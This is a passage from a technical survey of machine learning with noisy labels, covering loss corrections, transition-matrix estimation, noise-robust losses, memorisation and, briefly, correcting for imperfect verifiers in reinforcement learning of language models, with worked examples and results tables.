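In theory this favours backward correction, but its negative coefficients are a weakness in practice. Suppose a network has memorised that one claim received the label "false". The corrected loss for that label is −0.5 ℓ_true + 1.5 ℓ_false, which is about −1.0 at p = 0.1 and about −2.3 at p = 0.01, and falls without limit as p approaches zero. The network can therefore reduce its total loss indefinitely by fitting a single label. Under forward correction, the loss for that label is −log(0.7 − 0.6p), which never falls below about 0.36. Forward correction does not prevent memorisation, though, because the loss on a single "false" label is still lowest at p = 0.

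Liu and Tao (2014), in *Classification with Noisy Labels by Importance Reweighting*, avoid negative coefficients in another way. They multiply the ordinary loss on each example by the clean probability of its reported label divided by the noisy probability. For the 0.4 claim, a report of "true" gets the weight 0.4/0.54, or 0.74, and a report of "false" gets 0.6/0.46, or 1.30. The weighted average is again 0.4 ℓ_true + 0.6 ℓ_false. This method works with any loss, but it requires estimating the noisy probabilities first.

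Someone who wants only the right class can simply train an ordinary classifier on the reports and accept claims above 0.6 instead of 0.5, because a clean probability of 0.5 corresponds to a noisy one of 0.6. Natarajan and colleagues show that weighting the training mistakes has the same effect, with a weight of 0.4 for mistakes on reported "true" labels and 0.6 for mistakes on reported "false" labels. The "false" labels get more weight because people who accept claims too easily tell us more when they reject one.

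No correction restores the information that the errors destroyed. Recovering η involves dividing by 0.6, so any error in the noisy posterior is multiplied by 1/0.6. A noisy posterior estimated 3 points too high makes the clean probability 5 points too high. If people erred 40% of the time in both directions, the factor would be 5. In one of Natarajan and colleagues' experiments on small datasets, which used records of 270 heart patients, a classifier trained with their corrected loss got 83% of test cases right after they flipped a fifth of the training labels. After they flipped two fifths, it got 57% right, compared with 56% for always guessing the larger class.

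They also supplied wrong error rates, and accuracy usually changed little. This is only partly reassuring, because the true rates in that test were equal in both directions and the test counted only how often the classifier chose the right class. A wrong T can distort the probabilities without changing that count.

### Why the reports do not reveal the error rates

We can't estimate T and the classifier together by choosing the pair that best predicts the reports, because many pairs predict them equally well, as the opening section showed. For example, if 66% of people accept a certain type of claim, such a claim is true with probability 0.66 if annotators are perfect, and 0.6 if they accept 90% of true claims and 30% of false ones.

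The data do put limits on the error rates. Write e₀ for the share of false claims that people accept and e₁ for the share of true claims that they reject. Then

η̃(x) = e₀ + (1 − e₀ − e₁) η(x)

If the error rates add up to less than one, the second term is never negative, so e₀ cannot exceed the noisy posterior of any case. By the same reasoning, e₁ cannot exceed the probability of a "false" report on any case. Liu and Tao prove both bounds. If acceptance ranges from 30% for the least popular claims to 90% for the most popular, people accept somewhere between 0% and 30% of false claims and between 90% and 100% of true ones. Every combination in those ranges fits, and each gives a different answer for the claim that 66% accept:

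| False claims accepted | True claims accepted | Probability that the claim is true |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 0.66 |
| 0% | 90% | 0.73 |
| 30% | 100% | 0.51 |
| 30% | 90% | 0.60 |

Without a further assumption, one can conclude only that the probability lies between 0.51 and 0.73. That is enough for decisions that depend only on whether the claim is more likely true than false.

### Irreducibility

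Blanchard, Flaska and colleagues (2013), in *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise*, found a condition that singles out one explanation. True claims are irreducible with respect to false ones if no fraction of them, however small, has exactly the same mix of features as the false claims. If a tenth of the true claims did look like a random sample of false claims, nobody could distinguish them from false claims mislabeled as true. Mutual irreducibility means that the condition holds in both directions.

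Blanchard and colleagues prove that whenever the cases reported as one class differ in their features from those reported as the other, exactly one explanation satisfies mutual irreducibility and has labels that are right more often than not, meaning that the shares of wrong labels in the two reported classes add up to less than one. They call it maximal denoising because it has the most label noise of any explanation that fits and makes the two true classes as different as possible. It is the last row of the table.

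The condition holds exactly when η(x) gets arbitrarily close to 0 for some cases and to 1 for others, even if no single case is certain. For example, suppose each case has one numerical feature whose values form a bell curve in each class. If the curves have the same width and different centres, the condition holds, because almost all cases far enough out on one side belong to one class, and almost all those far enough out on the other side belong to the other. If one curve is wider, the condition fails, because almost all cases far enough out on either side belong to the wider class, and the probability of the narrower class never gets arbitrarily close to 1.

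Blanchard and colleagues argue that choosing the mutually irreducible explanation is the only method with four natural properties: it works for any pair of different observed distributions, it treats the two classes alike, its estimated error rates do not jump when the true ones change slightly, and if it accepts some pair of distributions as clean, it still recovers that pair after a little noise is added. These properties make irreducibility a good convention, but they do not show that the resulting error rates are correct. Every possible set of reports has one mutually irreducible explanation, so no quantity of reports could contradict the assumption. If the features leave real doubt about every claim, the method wrongly attributes some of that doubt to the annotators, and the mistake cannot be detected from the data.

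### Reading error rates off anchor points

Liu and Tao make the assumption more concrete by requiring at least one case that is certainly true and one that is certainly false, called anchor points. At a certainly false claim, η(x) = 0 and the equation above reduces to η̃(x) = e₀, so the share of people who accept that claim is the false acceptance rate. Nobody has to identify the claim in advance, because e₀ is the lowest value the noisy posterior can take. Similarly, one minus its highest value is e₁.

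Patrini and colleagues turned this into a procedure for any number of classes:

1. Train a classifier on the noisy labels with a proper loss, so that its outputs estimate the noisy posterior.
2. Take a large pool of cases, which need no labels. For each class i, find the case to which the classifier gives the highest probability of the label i, and treat it as an anchor point for that class.
3. Copy the classifier's probabilities for this case into row i of T.
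4. Train again, using forward or backward correction with the estimated T.

The third step works because the noisy probability of label j is Σₖ Tₖⱼ ηₖ(x). If the case certainly belongs to class i, the terms for all other classes are zero, so the sum equals Tᵢⱼ.

Liu and Tao consider the assumption mild, since cases far from the boundary between two classes usually have a clean probability very close to 0 or 1. "Very close" introduces an error that is easy to calculate. Suppose the surest claims have clean probabilities of only 0.95 and 0.05. People accept 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.95 = 87% of claims like the first and 33% of claims like the second, so the procedure estimates acceptance rates of 0.87 and 0.33 instead of 0.9 and 0.3. Correcting with those rates gives (η̃ − 0.33)/0.54:

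| Actual chance the claim is true | Share of people who accept it | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.33 | 0.00 |
| 0.4 | 0.54 | 0.39 |
| 0.6 | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| 0.8 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| 0.95 | 0.87 | 1.00 |

The error is negligible near one half, and a cutoff at one half remains correct because the two shortfalls are equal. The error is largest for the surest claims, which the procedure reports as certain although a one-in-twenty doubt remains. Wider shortfalls produce larger errors. If the surest claims reached only 0.8 and 0.2, the procedure would report 0.8 as certainty and 0.6 as 0.67.

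Errors in the classifier bias the estimate in the opposite direction. The procedure looks for the most extreme outputs, which are often extreme because the classifier is overconfident. If people accept every kind of claim at least 30% of the time but the network outputs 0.2 for one kind, the estimated false acceptance rate is 0.2, which understates the noise. Patrini and colleagues therefore usually used the case at the 97th percentile instead of the highest.

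Blanchard and colleagues used similar percentiles in a test on handwritten 3s and 8s. They corrupted the data so that 10% of the images with one label and 25% of those with the other were wrong. Estimates from the classifier's highest and lowest probabilities were 10.7% and 5.6%. Their preferred method searches for groups of cases that contain as little as possible of one reported class, allowing for sampling error in each group, and it gave 13.3% and 25.7%. They note that Liu and Tao, among others, had better results from extreme probabilities with different classifiers, so that approach depends heavily on how well the classifier estimates the probabilities. Later estimators relax the need for anchor points or replace it with other assumptions.

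### Patrini's experiments

Patrini and colleagues tested the corrections mainly by corrupting the labels of standard datasets to imitate confusion between similar classes. In MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, they corrupted the labels of five of the ten digits, for example by relabelling 60% of the 2s as 7s and 60% of the 7s as 1s. They did the same to five of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. In CIFAR-100, they relabelled 60% of each of the 100 classes as a neighbouring class. In IMDB, a set of film reviews, they flipped 40% of the labels for one sentiment and 5% for the other. The table gives the percentage of test cases that each network classified correctly.

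| Dataset | Clean labels | Noisy labels, no correction | Backward, true T | Forward, true T | Forward, estimated T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97.9 | 53.0 | 93.0 | 97.3 | 64.9 |
| CIFAR-10 (32-layer network) | 90.1 | 53.6 | 74.3 | 87.6 | 77.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 68.5 | 17.1 | 36.8 | 68.4 | 15.9 |
| IMDB (recurrent network) | 87.8 | 71.4 | 83.6 | 84.7 | 84.2 |

The uncorrected network scored 53% on MNIST because it had learned the distribution of the annotators' labels rather well. Most 2s in its training data carry the label 7, so a network that predicts the most likely label classifies a 2 as a 7. It gets the five affected digits wrong and the other five right. Someone who knew T could recover the true digit from the learned distribution, which is how forward correction reached 97.3%. When only 20% of the labels in each affected class were flipped, the most likely label was still correct,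 and the uncorrected network scored 97.5%.

Forward correction beat backward correction in all four rows. Patrini and colleagues argue that the reason cannot be statistical, since both methods are optimal with unlimited data. They suspect that backward correction does worse because it inverts a matrix, which can produce coefficients that differ by orders of magnitude and make training harder.

The estimated T did well on the film reviews and poorly elsewhere. Patrini and colleagues attribute the failure on CIFAR-100 to heavy noise combined with only 500 images per class. A more basic problem is that the procedure takes the example most likely to be labelled i as the anchor point for class i, which works only if no other class receives that label more often than class i does. On MNIST, 60% of 2s have the label 7 but only 40% of 7s do, so even with a perfect model of the noisy labels, the procedure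 would choose a 2 as the anchor point for 7. On CIFAR-10, only cats and dogs exchange labels in both directions, so the procedure should correct the other three affected classes but keep confusing these two. That would limit accuracy to about 80%, and the observed figure was 77.6%. On CIFAR-100, every class has the problem, and the estimated T did no better than no correction.

This failure comes partly from the labels, not just the estimator. If most pictures of cats are labeled "dog" and most pictures of dogs are labeled "cat", nobody could tell from the labels which animal is which. The impressive results at 60% noise used the true T, which provides information that the labels do not contain.

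Correction helped less with real errors. Clothing1M consists of a million pictures of clothes with unreliable labels, and Patrini and colleagues estimated T for it by comparing noisy and checked labels on a subset, without anchor points. An uncorrected network classified 68.9% of the test pictures correctly, compared with 69.1% for backward correction and 69.8% for forward correction. Training only on 50,000 pictures with checked labels gave 75.2%. Training the forward-corrected network further on those 50,000 gave the best result, 80.4%. One likely reason correction helped so little is that real mistakes depend on the picture as well as the type of garment, and a single T cannot represent this. Some loss functions tolerate some noise without any T, and a few of those available in 2017 beat the estimated correction on MNIST at 60% noise.

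### Programs that mark answers wrongly

In 2025, researchers again used these corrections, this time to train language models. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model writes answers to questions, a program called a verifier checks them, and training makes the answers that pass more likely. The verifier serves as the annotator. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a rule-based checker that rejects 12/36 because the answer key has 1/3. Other verifiers accept wrong answers.

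Cai and colleagues describe the verifier by its two error rates and derive a backward and a forward correction. The backward correction subtracts the false acceptance rate from the reward and divides by one minus the sum of the error rates. For a verifier that passes 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, the corrected reward is (1 − 0.3)/0.6 = 1.17 for a pass and (0 − 0.3)/0.6 = −0.5 for a fail. The average reward is then 0.9 × 1.17 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, as with a perfect verifier. The forward correction changes the weights in the training update and needs only the rate at which the verifier rejects right answers. On mathematical problems, both did better than uncorrected training, and the forward correction learned faster and stayed stable under heavier noise. El Mansouri, Seddik and Lahlou (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, likewise estimate how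 often rewards flip and then remove the bias from the training signal.

Correction may help less here than in classification, because the model only has to learn to favour right answers, not estimate the probability that an answer is right. Even without correction, right answers earn 0.9 on average and wrong ones 0.3. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) analyses a common training method and concludes that errors mainly slow learning down as long as the verifier accepts right answers more often than wrong ones. Backward correction divides the reward by the difference between these two acceptance rates, which is 0.6 in this example. If the difference is negative, training favours wrong answers.

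*Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* tested whether more computation can make up for verifier errors by adding both kinds of error while training two small Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on school mathematics problems. Increasing the number of attempts per problem did not close the gap in accuracy, even with substantially more computation, which suggests that the errors did more than slow learning.

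## Loss functions that tolerate wrong labels, 2015 to 2020

Forward and backward correction need the transition matrix, and estimating it from single labels failed on the harder datasets. An alternative is a loss whose minimum stays in the same place when some labels are wrong, so training doesn't require the error rates. Such losses exist, but they protect fully against only one kind of noise, and they identify the right class but not its correct probability.

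### Losses that add up to a constant

A loss is symmetric if its values over all possible labels add up to the same constant, whatever the classifier predicts. Mean absolute error is one example. If the classifier gives probability p to "true", this loss is 2 − 2p when the label is "true" and 2p when it is "false", so the sum is always 2. Cross-entropy is not symmetric, because its sum is −log p − log(1 − p), which is 1.4 at p = 0.5 and 4.6 at p = 0.01.

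Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry (2017), in *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks*, proved that symmetry protects against uniform noise, where every label has the same probability r of being wrong and the wrong labels fall evenly on the other K − 1 classes. Let R be a classifier's average loss on clean labels. With probability 1 − r the reported label is right and the classifier incurs its ordinary loss. Otherwise it incurs the loss for one of the K − 1 wrong labels, and those losses add up to C minus the loss for the right label. The average loss on noisy labels is therefore

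(1 − r)R + r(C − R)/(K − 1) = rC/(K − 1) + (1 − rK/(K − 1))R

The first term is the same for every classifier, and the second is the clean loss times a fixed factor. As long as the factor is positive, the classifier with the lowest noisy loss also has the lowest clean loss. The factor reaches zero at r = (K − 1)/K, which is 50% for two classes and 90% for ten. At that noise rate, every label is equally likely whatever the true class, so the labels contain no information about it.

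Symmetric losses are awkward to train with. *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (2019) traces the idea to 2015 work on two classes, including the unhinged loss, the only convex symmetric loss. A convex loss is bowl-shaped, which makes its minimum easier to find. In a symmetric loss, the losses for the two labels add up to a constant. If both are convex, each must also be concave, so each is a straight line, and a sloping line falls without limit. Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère (2026), in *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks*, extend this result to any number of classes, provided that the loss treats all classes alike. They also show that subtracting any loss's average over all labels makes it symmetric. Doing this to cross-entropy gives the unhinged loss.

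Ghosh and colleagues tested mean absolute error by corrupting training labels and scoring the networks on clean test sets. With 60% uniform noise on MNIST, accuracy fell from 99.4% to 58.9% under cross-entropy, but only from 99.2% to 98.0% under mean absolute error. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 78.1% under both losses with clean labels, and the same noise lowered it to 30.8% under cross-entropy and 53.3% under mean absolute error.

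### The right class without the right probability

Suppose that 66% of people accept a certain type of claim. Cross-entropy is smallest at a prediction of 0.66. The average of mean absolute error is

0.66(2 − 2p) + 0.34 · 2p = 1.32 − 0.64p

which is smallest at p = 1. The average is a straight line in p for every type of claim, so the best prediction is 1 if most people accept the claim and 0 if most reject it. A network that minimised this loss perfectly would give the same output for claims that 51% and 99% of people accept. Ghosh and colleagues remark in an appendix that the true probabilities minimise mean absolute error, but that is true of the distance between two lists of probabilities, not of the average loss over labels.

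Zhang and Sabuncu (2018), in *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels*, proposed a compromise. If the network gives probability p to the reported label, their loss is

(1 − p^q)/q

where q is a setting between 0 and 1. The loss approaches cross-entropy as q approaches 0, and at q = 1 it is half the mean absolute error. In between it is only roughly symmetric. With two classes and q = 0.7, the value they used in most experiments, the sum over both labels varies between 1.10 and 1.43.

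To find the best prediction, one minimises the average loss Σⱼ η̃ⱼ(1 − pⱼ^q)/q while keeping the probabilities pⱼ adding up to one. At the minimum η̃ⱼ pⱼ^(q−1) is the same for every class, which gives

pⱼ ∝ η̃ⱼ^(1/(1−q))

The network learns the noisy posterior raised to the power 1/(1 − q) and rescaled to sum to one. For q = 0.7 the power is 3.33, which turns a probability of 0.66 into 0.90. Sampling from a language model at a temperature of 0.3 sharpens its probabilities in the same way.

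The table applies the three losses to the running example, in which people accept 90% of true claims and 30% of false ones.

| Chance the claim is true | Chance people accept it | Cross-entropy | Generalised cross-entropy, q = 0.7 | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.90 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.97 | 1 |

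None of the losses recovers the first column. Raising the outputs of generalised cross-entropy to the power 1 − q and rescaling them undoes the sharpening, but this restores only the second column. Even that is impossible for mean absolute error. In *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification*, de Juan, Mazuelas and colleagues (2026) therefore object to a recent method that estimates T with robust losses. The method assumes that the predictor that minimises cross-entropy is also the only one that minimises the robust loss, which is often false. Someone who needs probabilities still has to model the errors, as Penso does to restore clean confidence. Penso also finds that calibration is more vulnerable to label noise than training is.

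The 0.4 row shows that these losses can also produce the wrong class, since with all three the model accepts a claim that is more likely false than true. When the error rates differ between classes, a symmetric loss no longer gives a rescaled clean loss, because each class has its own factor. The factor is 1 − 2 × 0.1 = 0.8 for true claims and 1 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.4 for false ones. Rejecting a true claim therefore counts twice as much in training as accepting a false one, and the threshold falls at a clean probability of one third, as it does with cross-entropy.

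Ghosh and colleagues prove a result for class-dependent noise, but it requires that some classifier has zero loss on clean labels, so the features must determine the true label in every case. Each class must also receive its own label more often than any other. The most common label for every case is then the true one, as in Angluin and Laird's setting. Ghosh and colleagues call the zero-loss condition restrictive, although mean absolute error did well in experiments where they did not know whether the condition held. On MNIST with randomly generated class-dependent errors, mean absolute error reached 97.1% accuracy, against 57.8% for cross-entropy.

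### Peer loss

Liu and Guo (2019), in *Peer Loss Functions*, address unequal errors without estimating them. They borrow from peer prediction, a way of rewarding people for honest reports when nobody can check the answers. One common scheme compares a person's report with a colleague's report on the same question and subtracts the agreement one would expect between their reports on unrelated questions. Liu and Guo treat the classifier and the annotator as the two people. For each training example, peer loss is

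ℓ(prediction for this case, its label) − ℓ(prediction for a random case, label of another random case)

where ℓ is any ordinary loss. The subtraction removes the advantage of copying a general lean towards "true". A classifier that accepts everything agrees with the mismatched labels as often as with the matched ones, so it gains nothing.

If the errors depend only on the true class and the two error rates add up to less than one, the average peer loss on noisy labels equals the average peer loss on clean labels multiplied by one minus the sum of the error rates. This factor is 0.6 in the example. Because the factor is positive, the same classifier minimizes both losses for any such error rates.

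The classifier that minimises peer loss does not always make the fewest mistakes. When ℓ simply counts mistakes, the best policy under peer loss is to accept a claim if people accept it more often than they accept the average claim. If half of all claims are true, the average acceptance rate is 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.6, which is the correct cut. If 80% are true, the average is 0.78, so peer loss rejects a claim that is 75% likely to be true. In general, peer loss accepts a claim when its probability of being true exceeds the share of all claims that are true. This minimises the share of true claims rejected plus the share of false claims accepted, instead of the total number of mistakes. *A Symmetric Loss Perspective of Reliable Machine Learning* (2021) similarly uses symmetric losses on corrupted labels to reduce the average of these two error rates and to improve ranking.

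Liu and Guo's exact guarantee therefore holds only for balanced classes. For unbalanced classes, they prove that the extra error is at most the difference between the two classes' shares, which is 60 percentage points when 80% of claims are true. They suggest balancing the data, but someone with only noisy labels does not know the true class sizes. One can also give the subtracted term a smaller weight. In the example, a weight of 0.36 restores the correct cut, but calculating it requires the error rates. Liu and Guo instead tune the weight on held-out noisy labels.

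Peer loss does not recover the probability either. With cross-entropy as ℓ, its average for a given type of claim is

−(η̃(x) − m) log(p/(1 − p))

where m is the average acceptance rate. This has no minimum. It keeps falling as p approaches 1 for claims with above-average acceptance, and as p approaches 0 for the others.

Peer loss often did well in Liu and Guo's experiments. On a balanced dataset of gene sequences with 40% of the labels flipped in each class, a small network classified 82% of test cases correctly with peer loss and 63% with cross-entropy. With the corrected loss of Natarajan and colleagues, which was given the true error rates, it reached 75%. Since that correction is optimal with unlimited data, the advantage of peer loss must come from how it behaves on a finite sample. On CIFAR-10 with 40% of labels wrong, the gain over cross-entropy was small, 83.8% against 82.1%.

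### How networks memorise wrong labels

With uniform label noise, the accuracy of a network trained with cross-entropy fell to 58.9% on MNIST. In theory, this noise should not affect which class the network chooses, because it leaves the most likely class unchanged. Accuracy fell because a real network is given only one label for each training case and can memorize it.

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, showed how easily neural networks can fit wrong labels. They replaced every training label in CIFAR-10 with a random one and trained standard networks without changing the settings. A network with 1.6 million parameters reached 100% accuracy on the random training labels and 9.8% on the test set, where guessing gives 10%. On ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 categories, a network fitted 95.2%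 of the random labels. When they randomised only some of the CIFAR-10 labels, the networks still fitted every training label, and test error rose steadily with the share of random labels. Fitting random labels took longer than fitting real ones, but only by a small constant factor.

Networks learn some examples sooner than others. Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, randomised between 20% and 80% of the labels in MNIST and CIFAR-10 and followed accuracy during training. Accuracy on held-out data peaked before the network had fitted most of its training labels, then declined as the network fitted the rest. They also trained a network 100 times from different starting points, each time for one pass through the data. With real labels, the network classified many examples correctly almost every time and others wrongly almost every time.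 With random labels, the examples differed much less in difficulty. The easy examples with real labels probably share a simple pattern with many others.

This happens because training combines the effects of many examples. Each label pushes the network's parameters in the direction that makes that label more likely. Correct labels on pictures of cats all push the network to associate cat-like features with "cat". The survey *Memorization in deep learning* (2024) explains that random wrong labels push in different directions and largely cancel out.

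In *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020) proved that even a linear classifier with nearly as many features as examples learns from the correct labels first and memorises the wrong ones later. The proof covers two well-separated clusters of cases with some labels randomised. At first the classifier is about equally wrong on every example, so the correctly labelled majority determines the direction of learning. As it learns, correct labels contribute less to the gradient because the classifier already predicts them, while wrong labels contribute more.

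Suppose 80% of cat pictures are labeled "cat" and 20% are labeled "dog". Cross-entropy pushes the network toward each label in proportion to one minus the probability the network gives that label. When the network gives "cat" a probability of 0.5, the correct labels push four times as hard in total as the wrong ones. At 0.95, the wrong labels push harder, with a total of 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.19 against 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04 for the correct ones. If the network could use only features that cats share, the pushes would balance at 0.8, the noisy posterior. But it can also use details unique to each picture, so it keeps learning until it reproduces every label.

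### Slowing memorisation down

Mean absolute error reduces the incentive to memorise wrong labels but does not rule it out, since a network that fits every wrong label also reduces this loss to zero. Zhang and Sabuncu compare how strongly each loss weights an example according to the probability p that the network gives its label. The weight is 1/p for cross-entropy, p^(q−1) for generalised cross-entropy, and constant for mean absolute error. For a label with a probability of 1%, these weights are 100, 4 (with q = 0.7) and 1. Cross-entropy therefore concentrates on the labels to which the network gives the lowest probability. These are the difficult cases when the data are clean, but many of them are mistakes when the data are noisy.

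Mean absolute error weights all examples equally, which makes learning slow. In a problem with 100 classes, an untrained network gives every label a probability of about 1%, so even correct labels have little effect on training under this loss. On clean CIFAR-100 data, Zhang and Sabuncu's network reached 39.9% accuracy after 7 epochs with cross-entropy, but never exceeded 38.3% in 2,000 epochs with mean absolute error.

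Early stopping uses the order of learning by ending training before memorisation begins. Researchers usually decide when to stop by tracking accuracy on held-out cases, and under uniform noise the labels of those cases need not be clean. Counting mistakes is a symmetric loss, because whatever class the network chooses, exactly K − 1 of the K possible labels count as mistakes. By the result of Ghosh and colleagues, accuracy on enough noisy held-out labels therefore peaks at the same time as true accuracy. Zhang and Sabuncu selected their networks this way.

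Early-learning regularisation, the method of Liu and colleagues, lets training continue but discourages the network from abandoning its early predictions. For each case it keeps target probabilities t, which it computes from the network's past outputs. It then adds to cross-entropy the average over cases of

λ log(1 − Σⱼ pⱼtⱼ)

where λ sets the strength. The term is lower when the current prediction p agrees with the target. Suppose the target and the current prediction both give "cat" 0.9 and "dog" 0.1, but the label is "dog". Switching to 0.1 and 0.9 would reduce cross-entropy by 2.2 and raise the added term by 1.5λ. If λ is above about 1.45, memorising the label increases the total loss. On CIFAR-10 with 40% of labels flipped at random, a network trained with plain cross-entropy first predicted the true class for many mislabelled pictures and later memorised the wrong labels. The added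 term prevented this.

### Systematic errors are patterns too

The cancelling depends on the errors being scattered across classes. Suppose 40% of cat pictures are mislabeled. The label "cat" outnumbers each wrong label by more than thirteen to one if the errors are spread evenly over nine other classes, but by only three to two if the errors are all "dog".

Accuracy in Zhang and Sabuncu's experiments reflects this difference. In each row of the table, 40% of the labels in every affected class are wrong. The class-dependent errors follow Patrini and colleagues' scheme, in which similar classes receive each other's labels.

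| Dataset and noise | Cross-entropy | Mean absolute error | Generalised cross-entropy | Forward correction, true T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, uniform | 81.9 | 67.0 | 87.1 | 85.1 |
| CIFAR-10, class-dependent | 80.1 | 45.5 | 76.7 | 88.1 |
| CIFAR-100, uniform | 48.2 | 9.0 | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| CIFAR-100, class-dependent | 42.7 | 8.2 | 47.2 | 70.8 |

Generalised cross-entropy beats even forward correction with the true noise transition matrix T when the noise is uniform, but knowing T is far more useful when the noise depends on the class. Zhang and Sabuncu suspect that when the confused classes look alike, the network becomes confident in the wrong labels, so the loss no longer gives those labels less weight.

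Wrong labels do more harm when the errors follow a feature of the case. Suppose annotators label almost every black cat "dog". Black fur then predicts the wrong label as reliably as other features predict the right ones, and the network can learn to call black cats dogs in the same early phase in which it learns to recognise dogs. Stopping early would not help, and early-learning regularisation would preserve the error because its targets would already contain it. A test on held-out labels from the same annotators would count the error as correct. A popular misconception is an error of this kind, since many people make it about the same claims.

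### Comparisons in 2026

Lemire Paquin and colleagues compared older robust losses with two of their own, including α-MAE, which combines the unhinged loss with mean absolute error. They also tested two schedules for the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters. One lowers the rate gradually, and the other keeps it constant until the last 5% of training, then divides it by ten. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-100 with 40% noise.

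| Loss | Uniform, gradual schedule | Class-dependent, gradual schedule | Uniform, late drop | Class-dependent, late drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 47.8 | 45.5 | 50.6 | 49.1 |
| Generalised cross-entropy | 56.4 | 40.2 | 64.1 | 49.0 |
| Unhinged | 59.9 | 42.6 | 65.6 | 64.8 |
| α-MAE | 65.9 | 42.0 | 64.4 | 65.0 |

With the gradual schedule and class-dependent noise, none of the nine robust losses tested beat ordinary cross-entropy. When the learning rate dropped late instead, the unhinged loss and α-MAE beat cross-entropy by about 16 points. One possible reason is that low learning rates help a network fit individual labels, and the gradual schedule spends much longer at low rates. A ranking of losses under one schedule may not hold under another.

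They also tested six robust losses on CIFAR-100N, which was labelled by real people. The losses scored between 54.3% and 59.4%, with α-MAE the best, but the comparison does not include cross-entropy. On WebVision, a set of web photographs with naturally occurring label errors, generalised cross-entropy scored 59.4%, cross-entropy 61.2%, and a symmetric version of generalised cross-entropy 74.0%. Robust losses can therefore help with real errors, although a loss that does well under simulated uniform noise may do worse than cross-entropy on real data.

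## Estimating error rates when no case is certain, 2019 to 2026

The anchor-point procedure estimates each row of T from a network's probabilities for a single case that is assumed to belong to its class with certainty. From 2019 onwards, researchers objected that such cases may not exist, that the procedure has to use the same faulty labels to find any that do, and that networks often estimate probabilities badly at single points. The replacements deal with some of these problems, but several still assume that anchor points exist.

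### Why one case is a weak foundation

If the case chosen for a class is really a mixture of classes, the estimated row of T is the same mixture of the true rows. Xia, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Are Anchor Points Really Indispensable in Label-Noise Learning?*, show that even a small error in T can matter. In their example, a case has clean probabilities of 0.15, 0.28, 0.25, 0.30 and 0.02 for five classes. Changing two entries of T, by 2% of the matrix's total, turns these into 0.16, 0.27, 0.28, 0.26 and 0.03, which makes the third class the most likely instead of the fourth.

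Finding the anchor points is also difficult. Patrini and colleagues chose between the highest probability and a lower percentile, but Yao, Liu and colleagues (2020) argue in *Dual T* that this choice requires clean data or prior knowledge.

Another problem is that if the network has memorised its labels, its probabilities make the annotators look almost infallible. More data improves the probabilities only slowly. De Juan and colleagues point out that the best achievable error at a single point shrinks in proportion to n^(−α/(2α+d)), where n is the number of examples, d the number of features and α a measure of how smoothly the probabilities vary. With α = 1 and ten features, halving the error takes 4,096 times as much data, compared with four times as much for an ordinary average.

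### Revising T during training

Xia and colleagues keep the anchor estimate, but only as a starting point. Their method, T-revision, has two stages:

1. Train a network on the noisy labels and estimate T from the cases with the highest probability of each label.
2. Add a correction ΔT to this estimate, and train the classifier and ΔT together. Stop when the predictions of the noisy labels are most accurate on held-out data.

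The second stage weights the loss as Liu and Tao do. If T is correct, the weighted loss converges to the loss on clean labels, but training is not guaranteed to find the correct T. Xia and colleagues rely on the heuristic that a good T should make the estimated clean loss small.

That heuristic can fail. In the running example, people accept 90% of true claims and 30% of false ones. Suppose most claims have an acceptance rate of 66%. They are then 60% likely to be true, so accepting them is a mistake 40% of the time. Under a wrong T, in which people accept 90% of true claims and no false ones, the same claims are 73% likely to be true, and the estimated rate of mistakes falls to 27%. Both matrices fit the reports, but the wrong one has the lower estimated loss.

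Revision helped in some settings and not in others. When Li and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-100 with half the labels wrong and the errors spread evenly, it reached 49.1% accuracy, compared with 41.9% for forward correction using the anchor estimate. In a test on CIFAR-10, they made anchor points scarcer by removing the tenth of images in each class that a network classified most confidently, and they moved 45% of each class's labels to one other class. Revision then scored 54.0%, and forward correction without revision scored 53.9%.

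### Splitting T into two factors

*Dual T* relies less on the network's probabilities and more on counting. It introduces an intermediate label Y′, the network's own prediction, and writes

T_ij = Σₗ P(Y′ = l | Y = i) · P(Ỹ = j | Y′ = l)

The probabilities of Y′ given the true class come from the network's output at an anchor point, as before. The probabilities of the reported label given Y′ come from counting what share of the training cases that the network puts in class l have the label j.

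For example, suppose every claim is plainly true or plainly false, and the network always puts claims in the right class but is overconfident. It gives the surest true claim a 98% chance of being labelled "true", and the surest false claim a 10% chance. The old procedure would take these as the acceptance rates. Counting shows that people accepted 90% of the claims that the network classified as true and 30% of the others. The combined estimates are

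0.98 × 0.9 + 0.02 × 0.3 = 0.89

0.10 × 0.9 + 0.90 × 0.3 = 0.36

which are much closer to the real rates of 0.9 and 0.3.

But if the network's probabilities had been exactly right, at 0.9 and 0.3, the same calculation would have given 0.84 and 0.48, while the old procedure would have made no error. The factorisation assumes that once we know Y′, the true class gives no further information about the reported label. This holds, for example, if Y′ always equals the reported label, but a network comes close to that only by memorising. The method therefore corrects for overconfidence, and can make the estimates worse when the network is not overconfident.

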